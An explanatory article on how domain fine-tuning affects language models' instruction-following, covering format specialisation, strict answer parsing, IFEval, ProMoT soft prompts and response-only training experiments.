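# Instruction-following after domain fine-tuning, and what rewording the prompt recovers

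## Fine-tuning, instructions and how answers are scored

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It learns to do this by predicting the next token across a very large collection of documents. Developers often train a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Domain fine-tuning aims to make the model better in one field, such as medicine or law. The fine-tuned model may then score higher on exams in its field but fail to follow a request to reply with a single letter. Sometimes the same model does much better when someone rewords the prompt. Researchers have studied this mainly in open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to about 80 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The results apply to models of that kind and size.

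### How a text predictor comes to answer requests

A model that has only been pretrained has learned only to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", extending a list of questions. The model may well have stored the fact that Paris is the capital, but it has not learned to respond to a question with an answer.

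Instruction tuning teaches this by fine-tuning the model on pairs of requests and good answers. As in pretraining, the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. But developers usually count only the predictions of the answer's tokens, not the request's, and they make smaller adjustments by using a learning rate typically ten to a hundred times lower. This procedure doesn't separate the content of an answer from its layout, so if every answer in the training set opens with an explanation and closes with a letter in brackets, the model learns that arrangement along with the facts.

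Software also wraps each conversation in a chat template before passing it to the model. The template adds fixed markers and role labels that show which text came from the user, and it ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. These markers appear in every training example and become part of the model's cue to answer.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shows how much this stage can change a model's answers. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then trained it further on people's rankings of its outputs. Human evaluators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model is unlikely to have held more knowledge, so evaluators presumably preferred it mostly because it was better at doing what people had asked.

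### Raw text or questions with answers

Domain fine-tuning takes two main forms. The first continues pretraining on plain documents from the field, such as journal abstracts or court opinions. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the purpose of this first form as internalising specialised information. The second trains on questions paired with answers, which is instruction tuning on a narrower range of data. In either case, the fair comparison is with the starting model, meaning the model just before domain fine-tuning.

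Raw text contains few requests, so training on it can weaken a model's ability to respond to them. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) continued training the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B on raw text from biomedicine, finance and law. When they prompted the resulting models without further training, the average score fell from 44.2 to 41.7 in biomedicine and from 58.6 to 57.6 in finance, but rose from 34.2 to 35.0 in law. When they first fine-tuned both the original and the specialised models on the test tasks, the specialised ones scored higher in all three fields, by 1.0 to 3.4 points. Scores on a direct probe of stored knowledge also rose, though only by 0.4 points in biomedicine and 0.6 in law. Cheng and colleagues call the harm to prompting drastic, which is strong wording for these figures. Still, in biomedicine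 and finance the specialised models did worse than the original when prompted but better after fine-tuning, which one would not expect if they had merely lost knowledge.

To fix this, they followed each document with tasks drawn from it, such as writing a summary or defining a term, and mixed in general instructions. The models then outscored the original LLaMA when prompted.

Many developers now specialise a model that has already had its instruction tuning. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, did so with about 534,000 medical examples, nearly all of them questions with answers, and kept each starting model's own chat template. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) notes conflicting findings on whether instruction tuning should come before or after training on raw text. Some groups try to combine domain expertise with instruction-following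 by merging, which means blending the parameters of the specialised model with those of a general instruction-tuned one. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) reports that merging a clinical model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preserved both clinical expertise and instruction-following. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, studied a wider range of models and found that merging did not reliably prevent losses.

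### Three ways to lose the same mark

Suppose an exam question asks which drug reverses an opioid overdose, offers (A) atropine, (B) flumazenil, (C) naloxone and (D) protamine, and requires only a single letter as the answer. A model replies, "Naloxone displaces the opioid from its receptors and restores breathing." The model named the correct drug, but a scoring program that looks for a letter finds none and records a zero.

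The model would also have scored zero by replying "B", which has the required form but shows a lack of knowledge, since flumazenil reverses a different class of drugs. It would have scored zero again by writing a new exam question about overdoses, as a pretrained-only model might. That reply would show that the model failed to recognise the task, but not whether it knew the fact about naloxone. A single mark therefore combines knowing the answer, understanding the task and giving the answer in the required form. Instruction-following covers the last two. The prose reply fails only on form. If a model replies this way because its training answers were all in prose, the failure is format specialisation, the habit of answering in the training format regardless of the prompt's instructions.

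These components can change at different speeds during training. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on German medical text. They merged each checkpoint with its starting model and tested it at 18 points during training. A language model acting as judge compared the free-text answers with those of the starting model. These preferences reached 90 per cent of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while multiple-choice accuracy needed 3.5 billion. Only six models allowed a direct comparison of the two speeds, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so Doll and colleagues treat it as a tendency. Ratings of clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while ratings of factuality rose until the end of training. This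 suggests that the style of a model's answers can improve sooner than their factual accuracy.

### What a strict score multiplies

Scoring programs differ in how much they forgive. Under strict scoring, an answer counts only in the required form; lenient scoring accepts it in any recognisable form. The strict parser in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), for instance, takes "Answer: A" and rejects small variations on it even when the choice is clear. A response from which the program can read no answer is an unparsed answer, and usually counts as wrong. The strict score is therefore a product:

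strict score = share of readable answers × accuracy among readable answers

Take an invented test of 100 questions with four options each, which one model sits twice under two differently worded prompts.

| Prompt | Readable answers | Right answers | Strict score | Accuracy among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 45 | 45% | 75% |
| Reworded | 95 | 57 | 57% | 60% |

The score rises by 12 points while accuracy among readable answers falls by 15. The model has not lost knowledge, because its parameters are unchanged. It may have given the same 45 right answers on the 60 questions whose replies were already readable, and only 12 more on the 35 whose replies became readable, which are perhaps harder. Random guessing on 35 four-option questions would yield about nine right answers. Most of the improvement could then be due to lucky guesses, since an unreadable reply scores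 nothing and a random letter scores a quarter of a mark on average. Constrained decoding, in which software lets the model output only permitted tokens, has the same problem because it makes every answer readable.

The product also bounds the share of replies that contained the right answer. With the original prompt, 40 replies were unreadable, and any number of them may have contained the right answer, so the share lies between 45 and 85 per cent. With the reworded prompt, it lies between 57 and 62 per cent. Because the ranges overlap, someone would have to read the 40 replies to tell whether the model gave more right answers with the reworded prompt.

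On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues scored answers with a program that recognised only the phrase "the answer is" followed by a letter in brackets. EuroLLM-22B-Instruct scored 31.8 per cent before medical fine-tuning and 48.0 per cent after it, while its share of unparsed answers fell from 40.7 to 2.0 per cent. Dividing each score by the share of readable answers gives an accuracy among those answers of about 53.6 per cent before and 49.0 per cent after. Fine-tuning changed the model's parameters, so this drop may reflect a real loss of knowledge, but the questions whose answers became readable may equally have been harder. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues attribute the gain in score mostly to answer format and do not count it as evidence of better general knowledge.

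A simple precaution is to publish the share of readable answers next to the score, as *Intention Collapse* (2026) does under the name of compliance rate. Even then, accuracy among readable answers doesn't measure knowledge alone, because the program can extract an answer and still fail to match it with the correct one. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) ran 36 instruction-tuned models on 15 tasks and compared a pattern-matching program with the verdicts of a large language model, which agreed with human markers 97.5 per cent of the time. On multiple-choice tasks, the program scored Qwen-3 32B 23.8 points too low, which dropped it about 18 places in the ranking. Unreadable answers accounted for only half a point of that, and matching errors for the rest. For Llama-3 70B on mathematics, however, unreadable answers accounted for 29.0 of the 30.4 missing points.

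### What IFEval checks

IFEval measures only instruction-following. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a simple program can check. The 25 types of instruction include word limits, required or forbidden words, a set number of bullet points, output in the JSON data format, and a reply without commas. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests a name, a location and a year, and adds "Use less than 487 words." The sample response names John Gamgee, London and 1876, and passes because it is under the limit. A short reply with the wrong name, or no name, would also pass because the program only counts words.

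Its strictest score counts a prompt as passed only if the response follows every instruction in it. A looser version also checks the response with its first line, last line or bold-type asterisks removed, and gives credit if any variant passes. This prevents a polite opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also pass a reply that breaks a word limit, because deleting a line shortens the reply. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9 per cent on the strict version and 79.3 per cent on the looser one.

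IFEval therefore does not measure whether a specialised model's medical answers are correct. A drop in its score also does not prove that the model will mishandle an exam question, because only one of the 25 instruction types, choosing from listed options, resembles the task in a multiple-choice exam.

### Forgetting, and what a new prompt can restore

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data. McCloskey and Cohen drew attention to it in small neural networks in 1989, and researchers long measured it as a drop in accuracy on old tasks. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) consider this too narrow for language models. They count as forgetting any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability in carrying out instructions. They measure knowledge separately from the share of answers a program can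 parse.

An average score can hide forgetting completely, because it stays the same if a model loses ten answers it used to get right and gains ten others. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare models question by question, and count a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. They also correct for guessing. On a four-option test, if a model scores 70 per cent and guesses whenever it does not know the answer, about 10 of those 70 points will come from guessing, and some of those lucky answers will be wrong the next time even if the model has lost no knowledge.

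They caution that even this corrected figure may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has. In their tests, for example, a model specialised in programming was asked in a plain chat format who was president of the United States. It might give a response followed by code, often with answers embedded in the code, which made it hard for the scoring program to identify the real one. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt eased the problem.

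The examples did not change the model's parameters. A new prompt cannot restore a fact that training has erased, unless the prompt supplies it. When rewording raises a specialised model's score, the model may previously have lacked the knowledge, misunderstood the task, or answered in a form that the scoring program could not count.

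## A model trained on true-or-false answers that answers everything that way

The term format specialisation comes from an experiment with an unusually narrow training set. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, on Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE). Each of the 2,490 training examples contains a passage, a statement, the question "Is it true or false?" and the answer, "True" or "False". Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on RTE from 48 per cent, about the same as guessing, to 92 per cent.

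They also tested the model on other tasks during training. Since mT5 had no instruction tuning, each prompt included a worked example to show the kind of answer required. After 300 training steps, 90 per cent of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". On prompts asking for English-to-German translation, the share passed 99 per cent after 500 steps. Each step used 64 examples, so 300 steps amount to fewer than eight passes through a small training set.

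Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 17.6 to 0.15 per cent. Translation and summarisation scores fell to zero, though mT5 had scored only 4 out of 100 on English-to-German translation to begin with. Scores held up on only two of the eight tests, both of which accept "True" or "False" as answers. On one, which resembles RTE, accuracy rose from 46 to 73 per cent. On the other, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it stayed at 50 per cent, so the model's answers had the right form but showed no sign of skill. The average over all eight tests fell only from 17.5 to 15.4, because the one large gain made up for most of the losses.

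### Correct answers in the wrong form

A reply of "True" to a trivia question doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. Two other training runs are more informative.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned mT5 on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions with options lettered A to D. The resulting model scored 0.05 per cent on one of the other tests and zero on the rest, this time including the two true-or-false tests. A model that picked "True" or "False" at random would get about half the questions right on the word-sense test, so a score of zero means that the fine-tuned model had practically stopped writing either word. The original mT5 had scored zero on OpenbookQA because it did not reply with letters. Many medical exams also use lettered options, so this run is closer to domain fine-tuning than the RTE one.

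In the other run, they fine-tuned mT5 to translate English into French. Asked to translate a sentence into German, the model wrote a fluent, complete French translation. The original mT5 had answered in German but stopped halfway. Asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, the French-trained model repeated the question, answered "Milwaukee, Wisconsin", and then wrote more questions and answers. These are only samples, but in both the model could plainly interpret the sentence or recall the fact, and its output would have received little or no credit under the scoring rules.

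More worked examples in the prompt somewhat helped the model trained on French translation. On Web Questions, another general-knowledge test, it scored 0.05 per cent with one example and 6.2 per cent with four, nearly half of the 13.0 per cent that the original mT5 scored with four. The model trained on RTE stayed at 0.05 per cent even with the extra examples. The difference might come from the training answers, since French translations vary in length and wording while RTE has only two possible answers, but two runs are too few to settle that.

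### What a model can learn from shuffled labels

Wang and colleagues used the gradient to test when during training the model picks up the format. The gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, and it gives the direction and strength of the adjustment that would make the training answers more likely.

They first made a second copy of the RTE data and shuffled the answers at random among the examples. Every answer in the copy is still "True" or "False", but it no longer depends on the passage and the statement. Some answers will be right by luck, but reading carefully wouldn't help a model predict them, so it can learn only to reply with one of those two words.

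They then took a batch of examples and calculated the gradient twice, once with the real answers (g) and once with the shuffled ones (g_format). To compare the two directions, they used cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (g · g_format) / (|g| × |g_format|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. A value of 1 means both gradients would adjust the model in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are perpendicular.

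Before fine-tuning, the similarity between the two gradients was close to 1, so training on the real answers would have changed the model in almost the same way as training on random ones. After 400 steps of training on the real answers, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, again using the same passages for both gradients.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the gradients from the real and the shuffled answers share a part of size 10 that pushes the model towards writing "True" or "False". Suppose each gradient also has a part of size 1 that depends on which answer goes with which passage, and that this part points in unrelated directions for the two sets. The similarity between the gradients is then 100/101, or 0.99. Once the model has learned to write only those two words, the shared part shrinks. If it falls to 0.5 while the other part stays at 1, the similarity is 0.25/1.25,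 or 0.2.

The format dominates at first because every example in the batch pushes the model towards the same two words. The updates that teach entailment differ from one passage to the next, so much of their effect cancels out when the training program averages over a batch. The timing also fits this explanation, since the similarity fell mostly after step 300, about when the share of trivia answers that were "True" or "False" levelled off.

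The model's accuracy on RTE was already rising while its trivia score fell, so the test does not show that it learned nothing about entailment in those first few hundred steps. We would also expect part of the later drop in similarity whatever the order of learning, since shuffled answers contradict what the model has learned by then. The similarity near 1 at step 0 is stronger evidence that the model learns the format first, which suggests that stopping the training early would not do much to prevent format specialisation.

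### Learning the format somewhere else

If a model learns the format first during fine-tuning, it should be possible to store the format outside the model. Wang and colleagues built a two-stage method on this idea, ProMoT (prompt tuning with model tuning).

The first stage leaves the model's own parameters fixed and trains a soft prompt. An ordinary prompt consists of words, which the model converts into lists of numbers before processing them. A soft prompt is a block of such lists placed in front of every input, and training adjusts its numbers directly. The mT5 experiments used 100 lists. The second stage fixes the soft prompt, keeps it in front of every input, and trains the model's own parameters. Because the soft prompt already makes the model answer "True" or "False", those parameters need little change to produce that format. Afterwards, users keep the soft prompt for questions in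 the training format and remove it for everything else.

The table gives scores after fine-tuning on RTE, with one worked example in each prompt. It leaves out translation into Romanian, where even the original mT5 scored below 2.

| Test | Original mT5 | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (% exact answers) | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| Web Questions (% exact answers) | 9.70 | 0.05 | 11.07 |
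| English to German (BLEU, overlap with a reference translation) | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 |
| XSum summaries (Rouge-2, shared word pairs) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |
| WikiLingua summaries (Rouge-2) | 4.59 | 0.00 | 4.84 |
| CB, similar to RTE (% correct) | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |
| WiC, word senses (% correct) | 49.69 | 50.00 | 51.41 |

ProMoT kept the TriviaQA score where it had been and scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning on RTE itself, at 92.8 per cent against 92.1. The order of the stages mattered. Training the soft prompt and the model together gave a TriviaQA score of 0.75 per cent, and using a random, untrained soft prompt gave 0.83 per cent. Adding a worked example in ordinary words to every training prompt, with no soft prompt, didn't help either, and the score was 0.03 per cent.

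The soft prompt alone, with the model unchanged, reached 91.3 per cent on RTE, just two fewer correct answers out of 277 than ordinary fine-tuning. It had evidently learned nearly the whole task, not only its format, so the model may have had little left to learn in the second stage. That may be partly why the model kept its other abilities.

The French run is better evidence because ProMoT clearly changed the model there. The model's score for translating into German rose from 4.0 to 15.5 and into Romanian from 1.8 to 18.5, while ordinary fine-tuning had left both below 1. Training on French translation evidently helped with other languages once the model no longer wrote French by default. But its TriviaQA score fell from 17.6 to 13.6 and its XSum score from 6.4 to 1.5, so ProMoT did not prevent every loss. Wang and colleagues note that a soft prompt is not guaranteed to absorb any particular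 amount of the format.

ProMoT's results show that a model can learn to judge entailment without losing its trivia. They don't show that the model with ordinary fine-tuning also retained the trivia and merely failed to produce it, because ProMoT trained a model with different parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning may have damaged both the format of the answers and the facts.

### When the training data asks for more than one format

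ProMoT needs special training software, but varying the training data may have part of the same effect. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned mT5 without ProMoT on a mix of RTE and French translation. Training on either task alone had cut its TriviaQA score to almost zero. After training on both, the model scored 15.8 per cent, close to the original 17.6, although neither task involves trivia. Its German translations and summaries remained very poor, scoring below 1.

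One explanation is that a model trained on two formats has to use the prompt to choose between them. Every RTE prompt stated the format by asking "Is it true or false?", but because the format never changed, the model could ignore the question and do just as well in training. If so, stating the format in the training data should help mainly when the format varies.

Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*. A vision-language model joins a language model to an image encoder, which converts pictures into a form the language model can process. Developers then fine-tune the combination on questions and answers about pictures. The researchers built theirs on Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already had instruction tuning. They looked through LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a widely used training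 set of this kind, and found no explicit instructions about the form of the answer.

They therefore made their own data from 5,000 photographs. In one version, each question came with an instruction about form, such as a set number of bullet points, and an answer that GPT-4 had written to follow it. They drew 100 such instructions from IFEval. The other version left these instructions out, and GPT-4 wrote its answers without them. To train the language model on text alone, they also made two versions that replaced each photograph with a written caption. They checked a sample of 100 examples by hand and found that 17 answers did not follow the instruction about form.

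To measure instruction-following, they used nine text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The prompt specified which word to output for each class, and they varied the words in three ways. "Natural" labels matched the class, so the correct output for a positive review was "positive". "Neutral" labels were arbitrary, such as "foo" and "bar". "Unnatural" labels were swapped, so the correct output for a positive review was "negative". A model that outputs "positive" for a positive review in this last case has used a permitted word but not the one the prompt assigned, so the test covers more than format.

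Their main score, F1, combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the words in the correct label that appear in the reply, and precision is the share of the words in the reply that belong to the label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct label is "positive" and the model writes "The movie review is positive." The scoring program drops "the", leaving four words, one of which matches the label. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.25, so the three extra words lower F1 from 1 to 0.4 even though the model classified the review correctly.

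F1 fell after fine-tuning in every model except the version of Llama 2 trained on text alone with instructions about the form of the answer. It also fell in models that saw no pictures during fine-tuning, so the pictures cannot be the whole cause. For both language models, with or without pictures, training data that stated the required form led to higher F1 than data that did not. In one printed sample, models trained without such instructions replied to a film review with sentences like the one above, while those trained with them wrote only "positive".

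*大規模視覚言語モデルに関する指示追従能力の検証* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2024), a paper in Japanese, reported an earlier version of the study that used only Llama 2. Stating the form helped there too, both with and without pictures. The only model whose overall F1 did not fall was the one trained with pictures and instructions about form, and even that model did worse than the starting model on the unnatural labels. In the later version, a different model was the one whose F1 did not fall.

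In the 2025 study, Shiono and colleagues also tried a remedy that needed fewer resources. They added their 5,000 examples with instructions about form to LLaVA-Instruct-150K, where they made up about 3 per cent of the total. F1 rose for both language models. The paper shows F1 in bar charts and gives figures for recall, which extra words do not lower. With Llama 3.1, recall rose only from 66.9 to 67.4 per cent, so the rise in F1 must have come almost entirely from shorter replies. With Llama 2, recall rose from 49.9 to 59.8 per cent, so the replies also contained the correct label more often.

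Shiono and colleagues describe recall before this addition as high and infer that the models could produce the correct label but did not follow the instructions. That is generous for Llama 2, because a model that picked one of two labels at random would also get about 50 per cent. The length limit could also have played a part, since the earlier version capped replies at 15 tokens and a long preamble can use up that space before the label appears.

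The added examples did little harm to the models' ability to answer questions about pictures. On a 60-question benchmark of this ability, the score fell from 50.4 to 49.4 with Llama 2 and rose from 45.4 to 49.0 with Llama 3.1.

### Weaker effects in other models and tasks

The collapse of mT5 is an extreme case. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM on French translation. PaLM is closer in design to most current language models, which process the prompt and the reply as one continuous text. Its TriviaQA score fell from 44.7 to 37.1 per cent, while mT5's had fallen from 17.6 to almost zero after training on the same task. PaLM lost much more on tasks close to the training data. Its score for translating into German fell from 23.9 to 3.8. With ProMoT, that score fell only to 19.3, but the average over all eight tests was still 3.7 points below the original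 model's.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested a wider set of tasks with Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned it separately on three classification tasks, where the answer is a label, and two generation tasks, summarising an article and writing a question that fits a given answer. After training on classification, the models scored almost zero on both generation tasks and mostly wrote labels, as mT5 had done. The effect seemed weaker in other combinations. For instance, training on summaries barely changed how well the model wrote questions, although training on questions made its summaries worse.

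Models trained on generation also did reasonably well on classification in general, but the scoring method makes this hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues scored classification by taking the permitted label to which the model assigned the highest probability. Like constrained decoding, this always produces a readable answer, so the scores could not show format specialisation even if it was there.

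A milder form of this problem may also exist, and it is harder to recognise. After training on XSum, whose summaries are a single sentence, Llama-2-7B did worse than the original model at summarising other kinds of text, including scientific papers and longer news reports. The model was still summarising, but Wang and colleagues count typical length and style as part of a format, and a model that writes one sentence where the reference has several would score lower for that reason alone. We can't tell from the scores whether this happened or the model really became worse at summarising. The milder form is probably more relevant to domain fine-tuning, where the training answers are often explanations or exam solutions and seldom a choice between two words. Narrow training also doesn't always change how a model responds elsewhere, since some models tuned on one kind of text still answer ordinary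 requests.

Yang and colleagues suspected that their prompts partly caused the near-zero scores. The prompts for all five tasks began with the same marker, "###", which a model might have treated as a signal for its training task. They repeated the experiment with prompts that began differently for each task. The model trained to classify Amazon reviews now produced usable summaries, but it still failed to write questions.

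## Models tuned on one kind of text that still answer ordinary requests

A model fine-tuned on one kind of text can still answer other kinds of requests appropriately. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models only on poems and found that they still wrote recipes when asked.

### Poems, recipes, sums, code and chess

Separate copies of Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, two models that had only been pretrained, were each fine-tuned on one of five small training sets. One set contained 571 poems, each paired with a request to write a poem with its title. The others contained 1,000 recipes, 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions, 374 requests for short Python programs, and 1,000 chess games. In the chess set, the input gave the two players' ratings and the output listed the moves.

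For comparison, the researchers gave another copy of each model ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied requests with carefully chosen answers. This copy and the narrowly trained one then answered the same general requests from the AlpacaEval test. A language model judged which answer was better, with a correction for length. Two equally good models would each win 50 per cent of the time.

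| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B, wins against LIMA copy (%) | OLMo-7B, wins against LIMA copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A reasonable answer can still lose to a better one, so a model with a win rate of 23 per cent may have answered more than 23 per cent of the requests. In the experience of Hewitt and colleagues, pretrained-only models have win rates in the low single digits, while models that give reasonable answers win more than 10 per cent of the time. Both models exceeded 10 per cent with four of the five training sets, though OLMo trained on Python barely did.

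The training left small traces in the answers. When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on recipes gave a list about states, with hyphens like those in the ingredient lists in its training data. Another model answered in ordinary prose but wrongly traced Georgia's name to a "King of Georgia". The chess models were the exception and replied to almost everything with a chess game.

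### Training on answers without the questions

Hewitt and colleagues also removed the requests from LIMA and trained only on the answers. Ordinary instruction tuning raises p(answer | request), the probability of each answer given its request. Response-only training instead raises p(answer | empty request), so the model can learn what answers look like in general, but not how to match them to requests.

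The resulting models won 43.3 per cent of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned Llama-2-7B and 43.7 per cent with the LIMA-tuned OLMo. Some LIMA answers begin by restating the question, which might have taught the models how answers relate to questions. After GPT-4 found and rewrote 99 of these answers, OLMo's win rate hardly changed, at 43.3 per cent. The chat template's speaker labels, "user" and "assistant", could also have helped, but Llama-2-7B still won 41.8 per cent of comparisons with the labels "A" and "B" instead.

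Hewitt and colleagues infer that the models had already learned which answers go with which requests during pretraining. To check this, they took pairs of requests and tested whether a model gave a request's own answer a higher probability than the other request's answer. Llama-2-7B did so in 80.4 per cent of cases before any fine-tuning and 77.4 per cent after instruction tuning. On this account, the pretrained-only model gives the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, but gives other kinds of text, such as a further question, a higher probability than either. The test is easy, though, because an answer about tiramisu shares many words with a request about tiramisu, and a model could match the two from those words alone.

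An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a separate response-only experiment with newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three students rated the models' answers to 805 requests. They accepted at most 6 per cent of the answers from the pretrained-only models, but 81 to 97 per cent after response-only training, depending on the model and the training set. After ordinary instruction tuning, they accepted 86 to 99 per cent.

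Leaving requests out of the training data mattered more when a prompt made detailed demands. On InFoBench, a test that splits each prompt into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 36 per cent of the requirements before fine-tuning, 69 per cent after response-only training and 77 per cent after ordinary instruction tuning. One prompt asked for exam questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-only model wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. A model can therefore respond sensibly to a request but miss details that a strict scoring program would check.

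An and colleagues got usable answers from Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 1,000 news excerpts that GPT-4o had rewritten in the tone of a friendly assistant. A GPT-4 judge gave the trained model 3.24 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.12 for the untrained model and 3.70 for one trained only on the responses in LIMA.

### Three rules written by hand

If so many kinds of training lead to ordinary answers, the change they need to make may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by leaving the parameters of Llama-2-7B alone and adjusting its output with three rules. At each step, the rules give every token a score, and the program combines that score with the model's own probability:

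new probability of a token ∝ model's probability × e^score

The first rule raises the score of the marker that ends an answer by 15/250 for every token written. After 100 tokens the score is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times more likely relative to a token with a score of zero. The second rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token that has already appeared, cutting its relative probability to about a fifth. The third rule changes the scores of 15 fixed tokens. It lowers the scores of words such as "I" and "should", which the model tended to use at the start of unhelpful refusals, and raises the scores of bullet points and new lines.

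None of the rules depends on what the user wants. The adjusted model still won 24.4 per cent of comparisons with the LIMA copy, about as many as the models trained on poems or mathematics. Without the rule about stopping, it won only 10.4 per cent, and removing either of the other two rules also lowered its win rate. Hewitt and colleagues chose the rules and scores by trying them on a separate set of requests. The experiment therefore shows that a simple change can be enough to make a model answer ordinary requests, but not that fine-tuning on poems makes the same change.

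### What the models had to lose

These experiments suggest that a pretrained-only model needs very little training before it starts answering requests, and that training on one topic does not confine it to that topic. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test a narrowly trained model as thoroughly as a general chatbot, because users can get it to do much more than its intended task.

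The experiments do not measure how much an instruction-tuned model loses in domain fine-tuning, because neither starting model had been instruction-tuned. Llama-2-7B won 2.4 per cent of comparisons before it was trained on poems and 22.9 per cent afterwards. The same 22.9 per cent would be a heavy loss for an instruction-tuned model that had started at 50 per cent.

The distinction between the two kinds of model has also become less clear because developers increasingly include requests and answers in pretraining data, which would make the result less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues had no assurance that Llama 2's developers hadn't deliberately included such data, so they added OLMo, whose developers hadn't.

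Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer pretrained-only model that already followed instructions fairly well, scoring 69.2 per cent on IFEval. They fine-tuned it on mathematics problems with solutions written by a larger model. Its score fell to 42.3 per cent when those solutions included long reasoning and 41.4 per cent when they did not, so long reasoning cannot be the main cause of the drop.

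The topic cannot be the main cause either. Huan and colleagues trained another copy on the same problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts and training reinforces those that reach the correct result. That copy scored 70.0 per cent on IFEval and did better at mathematics than both of the others. Its token probabilities also stayed closer to the starting model's. One plausible explanation is that a model's writing changes more when it imitates another model's solutions than when it practises on its own attempts.

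*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) also found that the benefits of fine-tuning were narrow, with models fine-tuned only on mathematics failing on programming problems and vice versa. Its tests count correct solutions, so a model could have addressed the request properly and still failed.

### Training data from outside the field

In *ONLY-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) asked whether specialist models follow instructions better when some of their training data comes from other fields. They began with small models and an artificial task in which each instruction is a rule for replacing letters. The rule "iss → art", for example, turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They kept the training set at a million examples and varied the number of different rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new ones, however many examples of each rule they had, while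 models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded.

These small models had no pretraining on ordinary text, so they could not have started with the ability to follow requests, as Llama-2-7B apparently did. The threshold of several hundred rules is therefore unlikely to apply to large language models.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a model pretrained mainly on code. With 20,000 programming examples, it averaged 64.2 per cent on tests of whether its programs worked. When they replaced 2,000 of the examples with general requests and answers, the average rose to 67.1 per cent, slightly above the 66.4 per cent it reached with 75,000 programming examples. When they replaced 5,000, the average was only 64.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to better instruction-following, but the tests did not measure that separately. Almost all of the gain came from one set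 of 164 problems and its extended version, where a difference of six points is about ten problems.

Zhang and colleagues measured instruction-following with Mistral-7B, another pretrained-only model. After fine-tuning on 20,000 examples of mathematics, code and logic, it averaged 25.3 per cent on IFEval. Fine-tuning on four times as much of the same data gave 24.7 per cent. When half of the 20,000 examples came from a general instruction set instead, the score was 36.4 or 43.9 per cent, depending on the set. They give no score for Mistral-7B before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the narrow data raised or lowered its score.

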